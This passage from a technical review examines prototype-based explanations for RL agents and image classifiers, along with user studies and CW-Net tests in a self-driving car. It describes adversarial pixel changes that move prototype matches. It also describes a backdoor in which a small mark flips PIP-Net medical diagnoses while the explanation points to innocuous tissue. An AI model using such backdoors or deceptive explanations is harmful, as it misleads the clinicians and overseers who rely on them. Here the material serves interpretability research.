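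Projecting only at the end probably caused much of this error, because it moves the prototypes when the weights can no longer adjust. PW-Net\*\*, which projects during training, reduced the error to 2.88, but its reward stayed at 112. PW-Net\* is a weak baseline in either version, so beating it by a large margin is little evidence of how a new method compares with careful human choice.

### ProtoSAC: training with prototypes from the start

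Shared-PW-Net and the manifold method both need a trained black-box agent to copy. Borzillo and colleagues called this a limitation and proposed learning directly from the task. *This State Looks Like That*, from ICML 2026, introduces ProtoSAC, an agent for continuous actions that learns this way.

ProtoSAC modifies soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that Proto-RL used for its exploration policy. SAC trains an actor, which is the policy, together with a critic, which estimates future reward. In a given state, the actor normally outputs the centre and spread of a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, and draws the action from it. In ProtoSAC each prototype stands for a cluster of states and has its own Gaussian over actions, and the actor mixes these Gaussians according to the current state's similarity to each prototype. In the usual notation for such a mixture,

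$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_k w_k(s)\, \mathcal{N}(a;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2), \qquad w_k(s) = \frac{\text{sim}(s, p_k)}{\sum_j \text{sim}(s, p_j)}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the centre and spread for prototype $p_k$.

Suppose a spacecraft is landing and has three prototypes: drifting left, with a sideways thrust of 0.8; drifting right, with −0.8; and descending steadily, with 0. If the weights are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the weighted average thrust is 0.56 − 0.08 + 0 = 0.48. A person can see that the thrust comes mainly from the resemblance between the spacecraft's state and the "drifting left" prototype.

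A mixture handles conflicting prototypes differently from PW-Net's weighted sum. If a state resembles drifting left and drifting right equally, the weighted sum gives a thrust of 0, which is also the mixture's average. But an agent that samples from the mixture, with a spread of 0.1, will choose a thrust near 0.8 or −0.8 and almost never one near 0. This is useful when either option works and the middle does not, as when a car has to pass an obstacle on one side or the other. At a bend that turns right and then left, steering straight might be better. The difference disappears if the agent uses the mixture's average after training.

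ProtoSAC performed as well as ordinary SAC on eight continuous control tasks, including pendulum balancing and lunar landing. This is stronger evidence for prototypes than successfully copying another agent, because ProtoSAC had to learn how to act while using them. But the usual versions of the pendulum and lunar lander tasks supply positions and speeds instead of images, and results on such versions would not show that ProtoSAC can learn a good encoder and good prototypes from pixels at the same time. Having to learn both together had made exploration difficult for Proto-RL.

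*This State Looks Like That* also describes ProtoSAC's explanations as more faithful than a black-box agent's. There is good reason to expect this, because the prototypes are part of the agent itself, not of a copy whose reasons could differ from the original's. Anyone who knows the similarities and the Gaussians can calculate the distribution of actions. As with PW-Net, though, the prototypes may group states that share little besides an action. One test would be to change one feature of a state, such as the lander's tilt, and check whether the similarities change as a person would expect from the prototypes.

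### Prototypes that cover a stretch of time

A single state may not show why an agent is in the middle of a manoeuvre. *Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning* (Dobravec and Žabkar, 2026) therefore uses stretches of recorded behaviour as prototypes. Its method, SGTP, sorts an agent's behaviour into a few recurring patterns, called scenarios, then explains each action by its similarity to a typical example of each scenario. These scenarios extend over time, unlike those in ProtoX, which are sets of single states.

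SGTP starts with a trained agent and records the embedding and the action at each step. It cuts the recordings into overlapping windows of fixed length and groups them by k-means. To choose the number of groups, the researchers measure how different the windows within a group are, using dynamic time warping, which can match two sequences even if one unfolds more slowly. They pick the smallest number that clearly reduces this difference and gives stable groups and patterns people can interpret. The recorded window nearest to the centre of each group becomes its prototype, so a person can watch it as a short clip.

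A second encoder turns each window into one vector. While the agent runs, SGTP compares the latest window with each prototype using ProtoPNet's similarity formula. It then computes the action as a weighted sum, much as PW-Net does. SGTP learns by copying the original agent's action at the last step of the window.

In Car Racing, the inputs are images and each window lasts 100 steps. Dobravec and Žabkar chose two patterns, driving forward and turning left, because the track is a loop. On new episodes, the typical error was 0.09 for each command, which is 4.5% of the range for steering and 9% for acceleration and braking. They do not report the reward SGTP earned in Car Racing, so it is unclear whether the copy can complete a track on its own.

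The small average error could also hide serious mistakes. For steering, an error of 0.4 at one step in twenty and no error anywhere else would give the same average. Right-hand bends are an obvious place to look for them, since neither prototype shows one. The low error is also less impressive because the window already contains most of the information needed to copy the command. It ends with the current embedding, from which the original agent computes its command in a single linear layer.

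In the other application, the agent controls solar panels and batteries at seven customers of a Slovenian electricity network, and its state is a list of voltages rather than an image. It acts every 15 minutes to keep the voltages within 5% of their normal level, and each window covers one day. SGTP found three patterns: low demand, ordinary daytime variation, and high voltages from strong solar production. Over 20 test episodes, the original agent earned 221.80, PW-Net 220.67 and SGTP 211.47. SGTP's loss of about 5% is 2.4 times its standard error if the episodes are independent, so it is probably real. PW-Net's loss could easily be due to chance.

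An operator may accept a small loss of reward for an explanation that covers a whole day, such as that a sunny midday calls for less solar output at the far end of the line. But SGTP's prototypes come from the centres of large groups, so they represent common behaviour. Dobravec and Žabkar acknowledge that the method does not select rare but critical states. They suggest adding these explicitly, which would again require someone to choose them.

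## Does similarity to the network match similarity to people?

A high similarity score between the current state and PW-Net's right-turn prototype doesn't guarantee that the two images share anything visible, such as the curve of the road. The score measures how close the images are in a latent space that training has shaped to produce the right answers or actions, and they can be close there for reasons that no person would notice. In that case, the phrase "this looks like that" would describe the calculation correctly but mislead most people, who will assume that the images look alike.

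Most tests of this objection use image classifiers, mainly ProtoPNet-style networks that identify bird species. Whether the results hold for agents is debatable, because game screens differ from bird photographs in several relevant ways.

### Image changes that people barely notice

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) state in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet should score two image patches as similar if, and only if, they look similar to a person. If the network matches patches for other reasons, a person can understand the match only by understanding the embeddings, which nobody can interpret. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both halves of the requirement on bird classifiers and found failures in each.

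In one experiment they looked for patches that score as similar but look different. They started with a photograph that the network classified correctly and a prototype with a sensible match, such as a prototypical head matched to the bird's head. They then adjusted the pixels to maximise

$$\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{k \in S'} s(z_k, p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} s(z_k, p)$$

where $s(z_k, p)$ is the similarity between prototype $p$ and the patch at position $k$, $S$ holds the positions of the original match, and $S'$ holds the positions where they wanted the match to appear. No pixel value could change by more than 8 out of 255, which is too little for a person to see. In one case the head prototype ended up matching the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had received before, and the network still named the right species.

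They tested this on 200 correctly classified photographs, trying to move each of the five best-matching prototypes. They moved at least one in 99.5% of the photographs with one encoder and in 93.0% with another. Adversarial training, a standard defence that adds such noise to the training images, cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered the classifiers' accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

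Ordinary photographs don't contain noise designed by someone with full access to the network, so this is weak evidence about everyday use. In another experiment, which needed no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues chose half of the 200 bird species at random and saved their training photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if a dataset combined two sources. People can hardly see the difference, but when the researchers removed the compression from a test photograph, the score of its best-matching prototype dropped sharply, and other prototypes often took the top places.

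The network's accuracy was 80.2% when the test photographs followed the same compression pattern as the training set and 44.8% when none were compressed. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so if the network did equally well on both groups of species to begin with, its accuracy on the affected species must have fallen from about 80% to about 10%. The network had learned to use compression to identify those species, but the explanation showed only a bird's wing or head next to a similar one.

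An easier remedy is to compress training photographs of all species at random, though this works only for a flaw that someone has already thought of. When Hoffmann and colleagues did this, accuracy was 74.7% with the mixed test set and 76.3% with the clean one. The scores also became much steadier, though not completely steady.

### Human and computed similarity in the HIVE study

Hoffmann and colleagues judged for themselves which images look alike, whereas Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, asked other people. They ran 19 studies of image classifiers with 50 online participants each, 950 in all. They tested two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree (which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree), and compared them with two methods that produce heat maps. The participants did not see species names, so they had to rely on the explanation.

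In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%, so its explanations hardly helped people spot errors. ProtoPNet had the widest gap between the two rates of the four methods on bird photographs, but its explanations were still a poor safeguard because participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions.

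In another task, participants saw four possible predictions, each with its explanation, and had to choose the correct one. They chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% expected from guessing. With Grad-CAM, one of the heat-map methods, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also compared the networks' similarity scores with people's ratings of the same matches. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, practically no relationship. They also report that ProtoPNet's scores disagree with people's ratings, but the evidence is weaker. The rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, and neither was statistically significant. They treat the lack of a significant negative correlation as a sign of disagreement, so a negative value apparently indicates agreement here. The reported p-values match a sample of only ten data points, which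 is too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

### Training for parts that look alike

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) responded to both studies by attributing the gap to the training labels. Suppose a set of cartoons has one class for pictures that contain a sun or a dog and another class for pictures with neither. ProtoPNet's training pulls images of the same class towards the same prototypes, so the network could learn one prototype that matches both suns and dogs. That prototype would classify the cartoons perfectly, but the picture used to illustrate it would show only a sun or only a dog.

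PIP-Net, also an image classifier, therefore learns its prototypes before it uses any class labels. As in SwAV, training makes two altered views of each image, but PIP-Net compares them patch by patch. A softmax gives each patch a soft assignment over all the prototypes, and the alignment loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} \log\big(z'_{h,w} \cdot z''_{h,w}\big)$$

where $z'_{h,w}$ and $z''_{h,w}$ are the assignments of the same patch in the two views, and the grid has $H$ by $W$ patches. With two prototypes, a patch that both views assign 0.5 / 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. At 0.9 / 0.1 the loss is 0.20, and it reaches 0 only when both views assign the patch entirely to one prototype. Another term pushes every prototype to appear at least once in each batch, so the network can't assign everything to the same one. People choose the alterations so that both views still look alike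 to them, and this is how human perception enters the training.

Nauta and colleagues measured the result on bird photographs with labelled body parts. They took the ten patches that best matched each prototype and calculated its purity, the share of those patches that contained the same part.

| Image classifier | Purity on test photographs |
|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | 0.36 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.46 |
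| PIP-Net, same type of encoder (ResNet) | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, newer encoder (ConvNeXt) | 0.93 |

The fair comparison is between 0.46 and 0.65, because the highest score also depends on a newer encoder. PIP-Net's explanations are also short. With the newer encoder, about four prototypes support the predicted species in a typical photograph, and its accuracy is 84.3%.

Purity is only a stand-in for human judgement. Two patches can both contain a wing and look quite different, and a prototype for "anything bright blue" gets a low purity score although people would understand it at once. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often find PIP-Net parts that don't represent a clear concept. Its method, YoursProtoP, builds on PIP-Net and adjusts the parts interactively to suit each user. The need for this adjustment suggests that a single training procedure may not match everyone's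 idea of similarity.

### Prototypes that people find unhelpful

People may learn little from a prototype even if it matches consistently. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues tested this in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2023) with a game of "Guess who?". Fifteen people saw the prototypes an image classifier had learned for a class and had to choose the class from ten everyday categories, such as toaster, mosque and snowmobile. They were right 98% of the time with prototypes from ProtoPNet and 55% of the time with those from ProtoTree.

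The same people then judged whether each prototype was useful for identifying its class. Everyone agreed that a prototype was useful for only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's. These figures sound worse than they are because unanimity is a demanding standard. If the 15 people judged a prototype independently and each had a 90% chance of approving it, they would all approve it only 21% of the time. The high score in the guessing game also suggests that a set of prototypes can be informative even if some of them are not.

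The researchers found clearer failures when they inspected prototypes themselves. They trained ProtoPNet on computer-generated scenes in which each class was a combination of simple shapes, such as a cube, a sphere and a cone. For one class, all the prototypes showed background, where a person would expect one prototype per shape, yet the classifier was still highly accurate. When they simplified the scenes so that no two classes shared a shape, both prototypes of a class showed the same shape, because one shape was enough to identify the class and nothing in training rewarded learning the other.

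Netzorg, Li and Yu (2023), in *Improving Prototypical Part Networks with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, responded to such failures by bringing human ratings into training. Online workers rated 700 pairs of a bird photograph and a prototype's heat map from 1 to 5. A second network learned to predict the ratings, and ranked unseen pairs in the same order as people about 90% of the time. The method then moved only the prototypes with a low average predicted rating, a minority in every network, so as to increase

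$$\sum_i \frac{r(x_i, p)}{100\, d_i^2 + 1}$$

where $r(x_i, p)$ is the predicted rating of prototype $p$ on photograph $x_i$, and $d_i$ is the distance from the prototype to the nearest patch in that photograph. The sum grows when the prototype moves closer to patches in photographs where its rating is high. This does little for a prototype that matches background everywhere, because all its ratings are low. The method replaces such a prototype with a randomly chosen patch that earns a better rating.

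Changing the prototypes alone made the classifier less accurate. With one encoder, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 53.4%, and retraining the network then raised it to 78.8%. On average across six networks, the predicted rating rose from 0.44 to 0.57, and a separate measure of how much of the heat map falls on the bird rose from 43% to 63%.

But the instructions told workers to rate how much of the highlighted area overlapped with the bird, so a wing prototype that matched a beak would get the top rating. The method therefore addresses the problem of background prototypes but not the gap between computed and perceived similarity. Netzorg and colleagues also found that several highly rated prototypes still highlighted the same part of the image. Such repetition remains a common complaint, and *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, which Zhu, Fan and colleagues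 presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, proposes a new way of learning parts to reduce it.

Netzorg and colleagues acknowledge that human raters may reject a prototype because they don't notice the texture or contrast that makes it useful to the network. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) leaves the prototypes as they are and measures which visual characteristics, such as hue or shape, made the classifier match a patch to a prototype. The pictures alone don't show this, so the measurements can correct a person who assumes that shape mattered when the match depended on colour.

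### Clear pictures with poor matches

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) is the largest comparison with human participants. It covers six prototype-based image classifiers and ACE, a method that extracts visual concepts from a trained network. The models were trained on photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. Davoodi and colleagues criticised HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and for marking prototypes with rectangles that often covered more than the area the network had responded to. Their own participants mostly chose between two options, but could also answer "both" or "none".

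They tested separately whether a prototype makes sense by itself, whether it resembles the part of the new photograph that the network matched to it, and whether people can work out the network's answer from the ten strongest prototypes.

| Method | Prototype makes sense | Prototype resembles its match | People work out the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
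| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

No method did well on resemblance. Even TesNet's matches convinced people less than half the time. People accepted about 90% of ProtoTree's prototypes as clear pictures but only 35% of its matches, so a clear picture of a prototype is a poor guide to what the network will match to it. Nauta and colleagues had earlier also found a low purity for ProtoTree, 0.14, though the two groups trained their own versions, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

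Participants' high scores for working out the answer may not mean that they found the matches convincing. Each prototype came with its class number and a confidence level, so participants could often succeed by noting which number appeared most often and with the highest confidence. Davoodi and colleagues also left out photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes did not reproduce the network's answer. This excluded most of ProtoPool's decisions, because only 12% of them stayed the same with ten prototypes.

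ProtoPool did badly even on the photographs that remained, and Davoodi and colleagues blame prototypes that belong to several classes at once. Shared-PW-Net, which uses a common pool based on ProtoPool's, could confuse people in the same way, although it has only six prototypes, so their number isn't a problem.

Davoodi and colleagues also explain why poor matches don't reduce accuracy. A classifier only needs a photograph to be closer to the right class's prototype than to the others, even if it is far from all of them. If the squared distance is 5 to the right class's prototype and 9 to another's, ProtoPNet's formula gives similarities of 0.18 and 0.11. Both are low, but the classifier still picks the right class. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the cats and dogs with a single prototype for each of seven classes, though the prototypes hardly resembled their matches. Having few prototypes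 makes an explanation quick to read but may force each one to cover more varied images. Agents such as PW-Net, which has four prototypes in Car Racing, are an extreme case.

### A bird classifier with car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek (2025) took the objection further in *Birds look like cars*. They replaced the prototypes in ProtoViT, a recent bird classifier that compares photographs with 2,000 prototypes, with the closest-matching patches from photographs of cars, then briefly adjusted the network. Accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.7% with one encoder, from 86.1% to 83.6% with another, and from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest. In one case, the network classified a bird mainly because its eye matched a headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4.

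The 2,000 similarity scores describe a photograph in enough detail for the last layer to classify the species, even if the prototypes are parts of cars. In the same way, a navigator can find a ship's position from its distances to a few landmarks, whatever the landmarks are. SwAV's encoder also learned almost as well when its prototypes were frozen at random positions. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes mean what their pictures suggest.

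People would distrust a bird classifier whose prototypes show headlights, so the practical danger is a substitution they can't see. Baniecki and Biecek also replaced the prototypes with patches from bird species outside the dataset, which reduced accuracy less for two of the three encoders. A non-expert looking at small patches of feathers would have little chance of noticing the change.

PIP-Net is safe from this substitution because it has no projection step in which someone could swap the pictures. Baniecki and Biecek manipulated it in another way, by retraining PIP-Net classifiers of medical images so that a small mark in the corner of an image would change the diagnosis. The mark changed the diagnosis in roughly 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the network and the data, and the explanation usually pointed to ordinary-looking tissue or bone instead of the mark. Looking through all the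 prototypes beforehand would not have exposed the manipulation, since the pictures come from images without the mark. Baniecki and Biecek recommend considering networks that use named concepts instead, because a person can at least check whether each concept is present.

### What carries over to agents

The experiment that moved a match from a bird's head to its stomach has no direct counterpart for ProtoX and PW-Net, because they compare whole states and highlight no region. Their similarity may differ from people's just as much, but the difference is harder to see. A patch at least limits the guessing to one part of the image, while a whole Pong screen could match because of the ball, either paddle or the score. Ragodos and colleagues tried to narrow down the reasons for ProtoX's matches by covering parts of a prototype, but this tested the imitator's similarity, not the agent's own network.

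A bad match is also less likely to look wrong in a game than in the bird studies, where participants could reject a match because it paired a wing with a head. Two screens from the same game share their colours, layout and background, so people might call almost any pair similar. Their ratings would then be weak evidence that the network's scores match human judgement. A better test would show people the current state beside two prototypes, one with a high score and one with a low score, and ask which is more similar. If they picked the high-scoring prototype no more often than chance, the scores would not reflect any similarity they can see. The published evaluation of ProtoX included no test with people.

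Successive frames raise the opposite problem from the one Hoffmann and colleagues found. A bird classifier shouldn't react to a change of a few pixels, but an agent often must, because those pixels may show the ball. ProtoX's fidelity at flip points, where the agent changes its action, shows that its distances respond to small changes that matter. But a person who sees a prototype for running and one for jumping, recorded a moment apart, may be unable to find the change that makes the current state closer to one than to the other.

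A still picture can also hide speed and direction. Suppose two Pong states have the same latest frame, but the ball is rising in one and falling in the other. The agent can tell them apart because it receives four frames, but a person shown only the last one sees the same picture with opposite actions. Showing all four frames or a short clip would easily fix this. SGTP's prototypes are already stretches of behaviour that people can watch, though its results for copying error and reward don't show whether people read the motion correctly.

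PW-Net gave a result partly similar to that of the car prototypes. It matched the original agent's reward with averaged embeddings as prototypes, though only in environments without images. Reward, like accuracy, therefore seems a poor test of what prototypes mean. A closer equivalent of the car-prototype test would be to give a Car Racing agent prototypes from an unrelated game and let its projection networks adapt. If the agent still drove well, there would be little reason to trust its similarity scores as descriptions of the road.

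PW-Net's explanation is harder to change without changing its output than those of the large classifiers. It has two prototypes with fixed weights of +1 and −1, so a change to the image can alter the explanation but not the steering only if both similarities rise or fall by the same amount. In a classifier with 2,000 prototypes, the similarities can change in far more ways without changing the answer.

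Purity would be easier to measure for agents than for birds, because a simulator records where everything is. If a prototype seems to show a falling ball, one could count how many of its ten nearest states contain a falling ball. Ragodos and colleagues did something similar by eye when they overlaid Seaquest states, and the result cast doubt on the idea that one prototype represented surfacing for oxygen.

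## Do prototypes help people predict what an agent will do?

Prototypes may be useful to a person who doesn't judge the similarity of scenes as the network does. Someone who has noticed that a car brakes whenever its braking prototype scores highly can use a high score to predict braking, even if they can't tell what the network found similar. Only experiments with people can show whether prototypes help them predict what an agent will do. Researchers have run such experiments with PW-Net and the manifold method, and PW-Net's lead author later tested a related system in a real self-driving car.

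### What a user study can measure

Some studies ask people how much they like an explanation, for example how clear or convincing they find it. But people can like a wrong explanation. Ragodos and colleagues say that ProtoX's bad Mario agent ran into the Goomba because it looked only at the sky. This explanation is easy to understand and remember, but they did not test it on the agent itself.

Other studies measure how much people trust the agent. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2019), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for increasing user trust in deep reinforcement learning*, gave people graphs of how well a game-playing agent was doing and how well it would play in similar situations, with a written explanation of the graphs. This significantly raised people's trust in the agent and their acceptance of it, which is an improvement only if they had trusted it too little before.

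Trust calibration is the degree to which people trust an agent when it deserves trust and distrust it when it doesn't. In an invented example, three people rate whether a car will drive safely in each of 20 scenes, from 1 (certainly unsafe) to 5 (certainly safe). The car drives safely in ten scenes and crashes in the other ten. Each person lets it drive if their rating is above 3.

| Person | Rating in the safe scenes | Rating in the unsafe scenes | Average rating | Right decisions |
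|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the car everywhere | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 of 20 |
| Distrusts the car everywhere | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 of 20 |
| Trusts the car only where it is safe | 4 | 2 | 3 | 20 of 20 |

If an explanation made the distrustful person trust the car everywhere, the average rating would double but the number of right decisions would not increase. An explanation that taught the trusting person to spot the unsafe scenes would prevent ten crashes, even though it would lower the average rating from 4 to 3.

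In a prediction test, people say what they expect the agent to do next. Prediction is more specific than trust calibration, since a person may expect a car to have trouble with an obstacle without knowing whether it will brake or swerve. Someone supervising an agent needs both skills to decide whether to step in before a mistake happens. Liking the explanation doesn't help with that decision, and trusting the agent too much makes it harder.

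Tests of whether people can predict an agent's actions should also include moments when the agent switches to a different action. A person who always guesses that the agent will repeat its previous action will usually be right, with or without an explanation, as will an imitation-learning agent that copies the previous action.

### Hand-picked and learned prototypes in front of users

*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, by Kenny, Tucker and Shah, reports that people calibrated their trust better and performed better at their task with PW-Net than with standard explanations or a black-box agent. According to Vamshi and Yang, the hand-picked prototypes helped people form an accurate idea of how the agent behaves and why, and predict both its successes and failures.

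If a study compares prototypes only with no explanation, people shown prototypes may do better because they have more information about the agent, and almost any other information might have helped as much. This is less likely to account for PW-Net's advantage, which was over standard explanations. But the prototypes in that study were hand-picked for clarity, so the result may not hold for learned ones.

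Vamshi and Yang tested learned prototypes in Car Racing, which they chose because non-experts understand driving. Fifty people took part in two groups of 25. One group saw the prototypes the manifold method had selected. The control group saw none, and read that the car had learned from millions of simulations to complete the track as fast as possible and that no explanation was available.

Both groups then looked at the same 20 scenes and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. Ten scenes came from the ordinary game, in which the agent drove safely. The other ten came from a modified version, in which new types of road and red obstacles made the agent fail.

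The two groups rated the car's safety similarly in the ordinary scenes. In the altered scenes, people who had seen the prototypes gave more accurate ratings, while the control group tended to overestimate the car's safety. The prototypes seem to have helped people judge how much to trust the car. If the prototypes had only made people more suspicious in general, their ratings should have dropped in the ordinary scenes as well.

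Vamshi and Yang take this to show that prototypes help people anticipate failures, but they report no significance test. With only 25 people in each group, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a large difference (about 0.8 standard deviations) and would often miss a smaller one. The difference in the altered scenes could therefore be partly or wholly due to chance.

Even if the difference is real, the prototypes may have produced it without explaining the agent's decisions. They are pictures from the ordinary game, so they showed one group what the car normally encountered. When a red obstacle appeared, that group could see that nothing like it was in the pictures and guess that the car was unprepared. The control group had no way of knowing that the obstacles were new to the car, and the text about millions of simulations may even have reassured them.

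Randomly chosen screenshots of the ordinary track might have had the same effect as the prototypes. A third group that saw such screenshots would have tested this. In this study the agent also drove safely in familiar scenes and failed in unfamiliar ones, so people could predict the outcome just by recognising an odd picture. A better set of scenes would include altered ones that the car can handle, such as a track with grass of a different colour, and ordinary ones where it goes off the road.

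Noticing that an agent is in unfamiliar surroundings is still useful, and prototypes may be a convenient way to show what familiar surroundings look like. But this is a smaller benefit than understanding why the agent turns or brakes. Participants were shown the prototypes as a general explanation of the agent, so the study did not test whether the similarity scores for a particular scene help anyone. They were also asked about safety, not about which action the car would take.

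It is also not entirely clear which network failed. Vamshi and Yang write that they evaluated the pre-trained black-box model in both kinds of scene for the user study. If the failures came from that model, the prototypes helped people judge the original agent, although they are meant to explain PW-Net's actions. The two networks drive about equally well on the ordinary track, but they may not fail in the same way at a red obstacle.

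The participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the learned and hand-picked prototypes represented their actions. The ratings were about the same for acceleration, but people slightly preferred the hand-picked prototypes for braking and for left and right turns. The acceleration result is mildly reassuring, because the manifold method's way of turning driving commands into classes could have produced an acceleration prototype that showed a bend.

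Vamshi and Yang conclude that the two kinds of prototype are comparably interpretable, but their ratings show only that people found the pictures about equally representative. No group used the hand-picked prototypes to judge the 20 scenes, so the study doesn't show whether the small loss in clarity makes people worse at anticipating failures. Such a group would also have allowed a comparison with the earlier study on PW-Net.

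### From prototypes to types of traffic situation

Kenny, Shah and seven colleagues from Motional, which builds self-driving cars, developed CW-Net (concept-wrapper network). It uses named types of traffic situation, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", instead of prototypes. People define and label these types in advance, whereas ProtoX's scenarios group states by what the agent does in them.

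Kenny and colleagues first described CW-Net in November 2024. *Nature* published the work on 2 September 2026, as the technology newsletter The Rundown reports in *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

CW-Net explains the car's planner, which decides where the car should go next. A separate perception system turns the sensor data into a symbolic description of the scene, and the planner receives this description instead of pixels. It lists the car itself, other road users, the map and the route. The planner therefore does not have to learn that a van and a lorry in different images are both vehicles, whereas an agent that plays Car Racing has to learn to find even the edge of the road.

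One network, $H$, turns the symbolic description $s$ into an embedding $h$. Another proposes $k$ candidate paths, $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_k$. For each path, an encoder $E$ combines the scene embedding and the path into a vector $z_i = E(h, \tau_i)$, and a last layer $R$ turns that vector into a score, $r_i = R(z_i)$. The score measures how closely the path resembles what a human driver would do, and the car follows the path with the highest score. The planner learned to score paths by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, in this case 80 hours of expert driving.

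CW-Net replaces only the last layer, as PW-Net does. In its place are a classifier $C$, which gives each path a probability for every type of situation, and a new scoring layer $R'$:

$$r'_i = R'\big(C(z_i)\big)$$

The two layers train together while the rest of the planner stays fixed. The classifier learns from the human labels, and the scoring layer learns to choose the same path as the original planner. A screen in the car shows the probabilities for the chosen path.

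In this invented example, the scoring layer adds 4 times the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" and subtracts 2 times the probability of "close to another vehicle".

| Candidate path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 80% | 20% | 2.8 |
| Keep going | 55% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Swerve left | 30% | 70% | −0.2 |

The car brakes, and the screen shows probabilities of 80% and 20%. These probabilities alone determine the score, so if the probability of a stopped vehicle for the braking path fell to 30%, that path's score would drop to 0.8 and the car would keep going.

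The probabilities are harder to interpret than their names suggest, because they must depend on the path as well as the scene. All three rows describe the same road at the same moment, so if the probabilities depended on the road alone, every path would get the same score and the planner could not choose between them. An 80% probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" may therefore partly mean that a human driver would brake here. PW-Net has a related weakness, because its similarity to a right-turn prototype may reflect little more than how far the original agent would steer.

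The classifier also made many mistakes. On held-out data, the 2024 version had a precision of 23% and a recall of 77%. At these rates, if a type of situation applied to 100 of 1,000 scenes, the classifier would find 77 of them and wrongly flag about 258 others. Because the planner acts on these mistaken classifications, an explanation can correctly report what the planner relied on and still be wrong about what is happening on the road.

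MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that CW-Net was trained on 130 million labelled scenes for the published research, and describes its classifications as accurate in a wide range of settings. The Rundown notes that the supplementary results in *Nature* still show classification errors.

CW-Net hardly affected driving performance. In simulations based on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives, all measures stayed within 1% of the original planner's.

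### Three situations on the test track

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a real car and tested it on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver switched on self-driving at the start of each test and took over if the car became unsafe. An engineer and a researcher rode along. In three situations, the driver had a plausible but wrong idea of why the car behaved as it did.

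In one test, the car kept stopping shortly before a zone where passengers get in and out. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver moved the car farther from them and switched self-driving back on, the probability fell and the car drove off. This supports the explanation that the parked cars made it stop, although moving a car can change more than its distance from other cars. The test used a variant of CW-Net in which the classifier runs alongside the planner's original scoring layer and its probabilities don't determine the path, so the high probability may not have caused the stop.

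In another situation, the car braked beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before the car stopped, though no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone and repeated the drive, the car stopped at the same place. The two drives were nearly identical. With the recordings aligned in time, the distance between the probability curves was 1.12 and between the speed curves 1.6, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events.

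This intervention shows that the cone did not cause the stop. ProtoX's claim about the blue sky was not tested in this way. CW-Net's design supports the rest of the explanation, because the planner can score paths only through the probabilities. But the test doesn't show what on that stretch of road made the planner respond as if a vehicle were standing there.

The third situation involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely each time, and the driver assumed that the planner had accounted for the cyclist. But the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. As the driver noticed this, they switched on self-driving at lower and lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

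A prediction test alone could have missed this problem, because the driver correctly expected the car to stop each time. The mistaken belief would have mattered only when conditions changed, for example if the car had approached too fast for the backup system to react in time. The explanation made the driver more cautious without changing their correct predictions for the cases they had seen, which is a good reason to measure trust calibration as well.

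The later analysis was also needed to find the fault. A reading below 1% could mean that the planner received no information about cyclists, that its training data contained too few of them, that its training loss was poorly chosen, or that the classifier had missed a cyclist the planner was responding to. Kenny and colleagues suggest the first three as possible causes.

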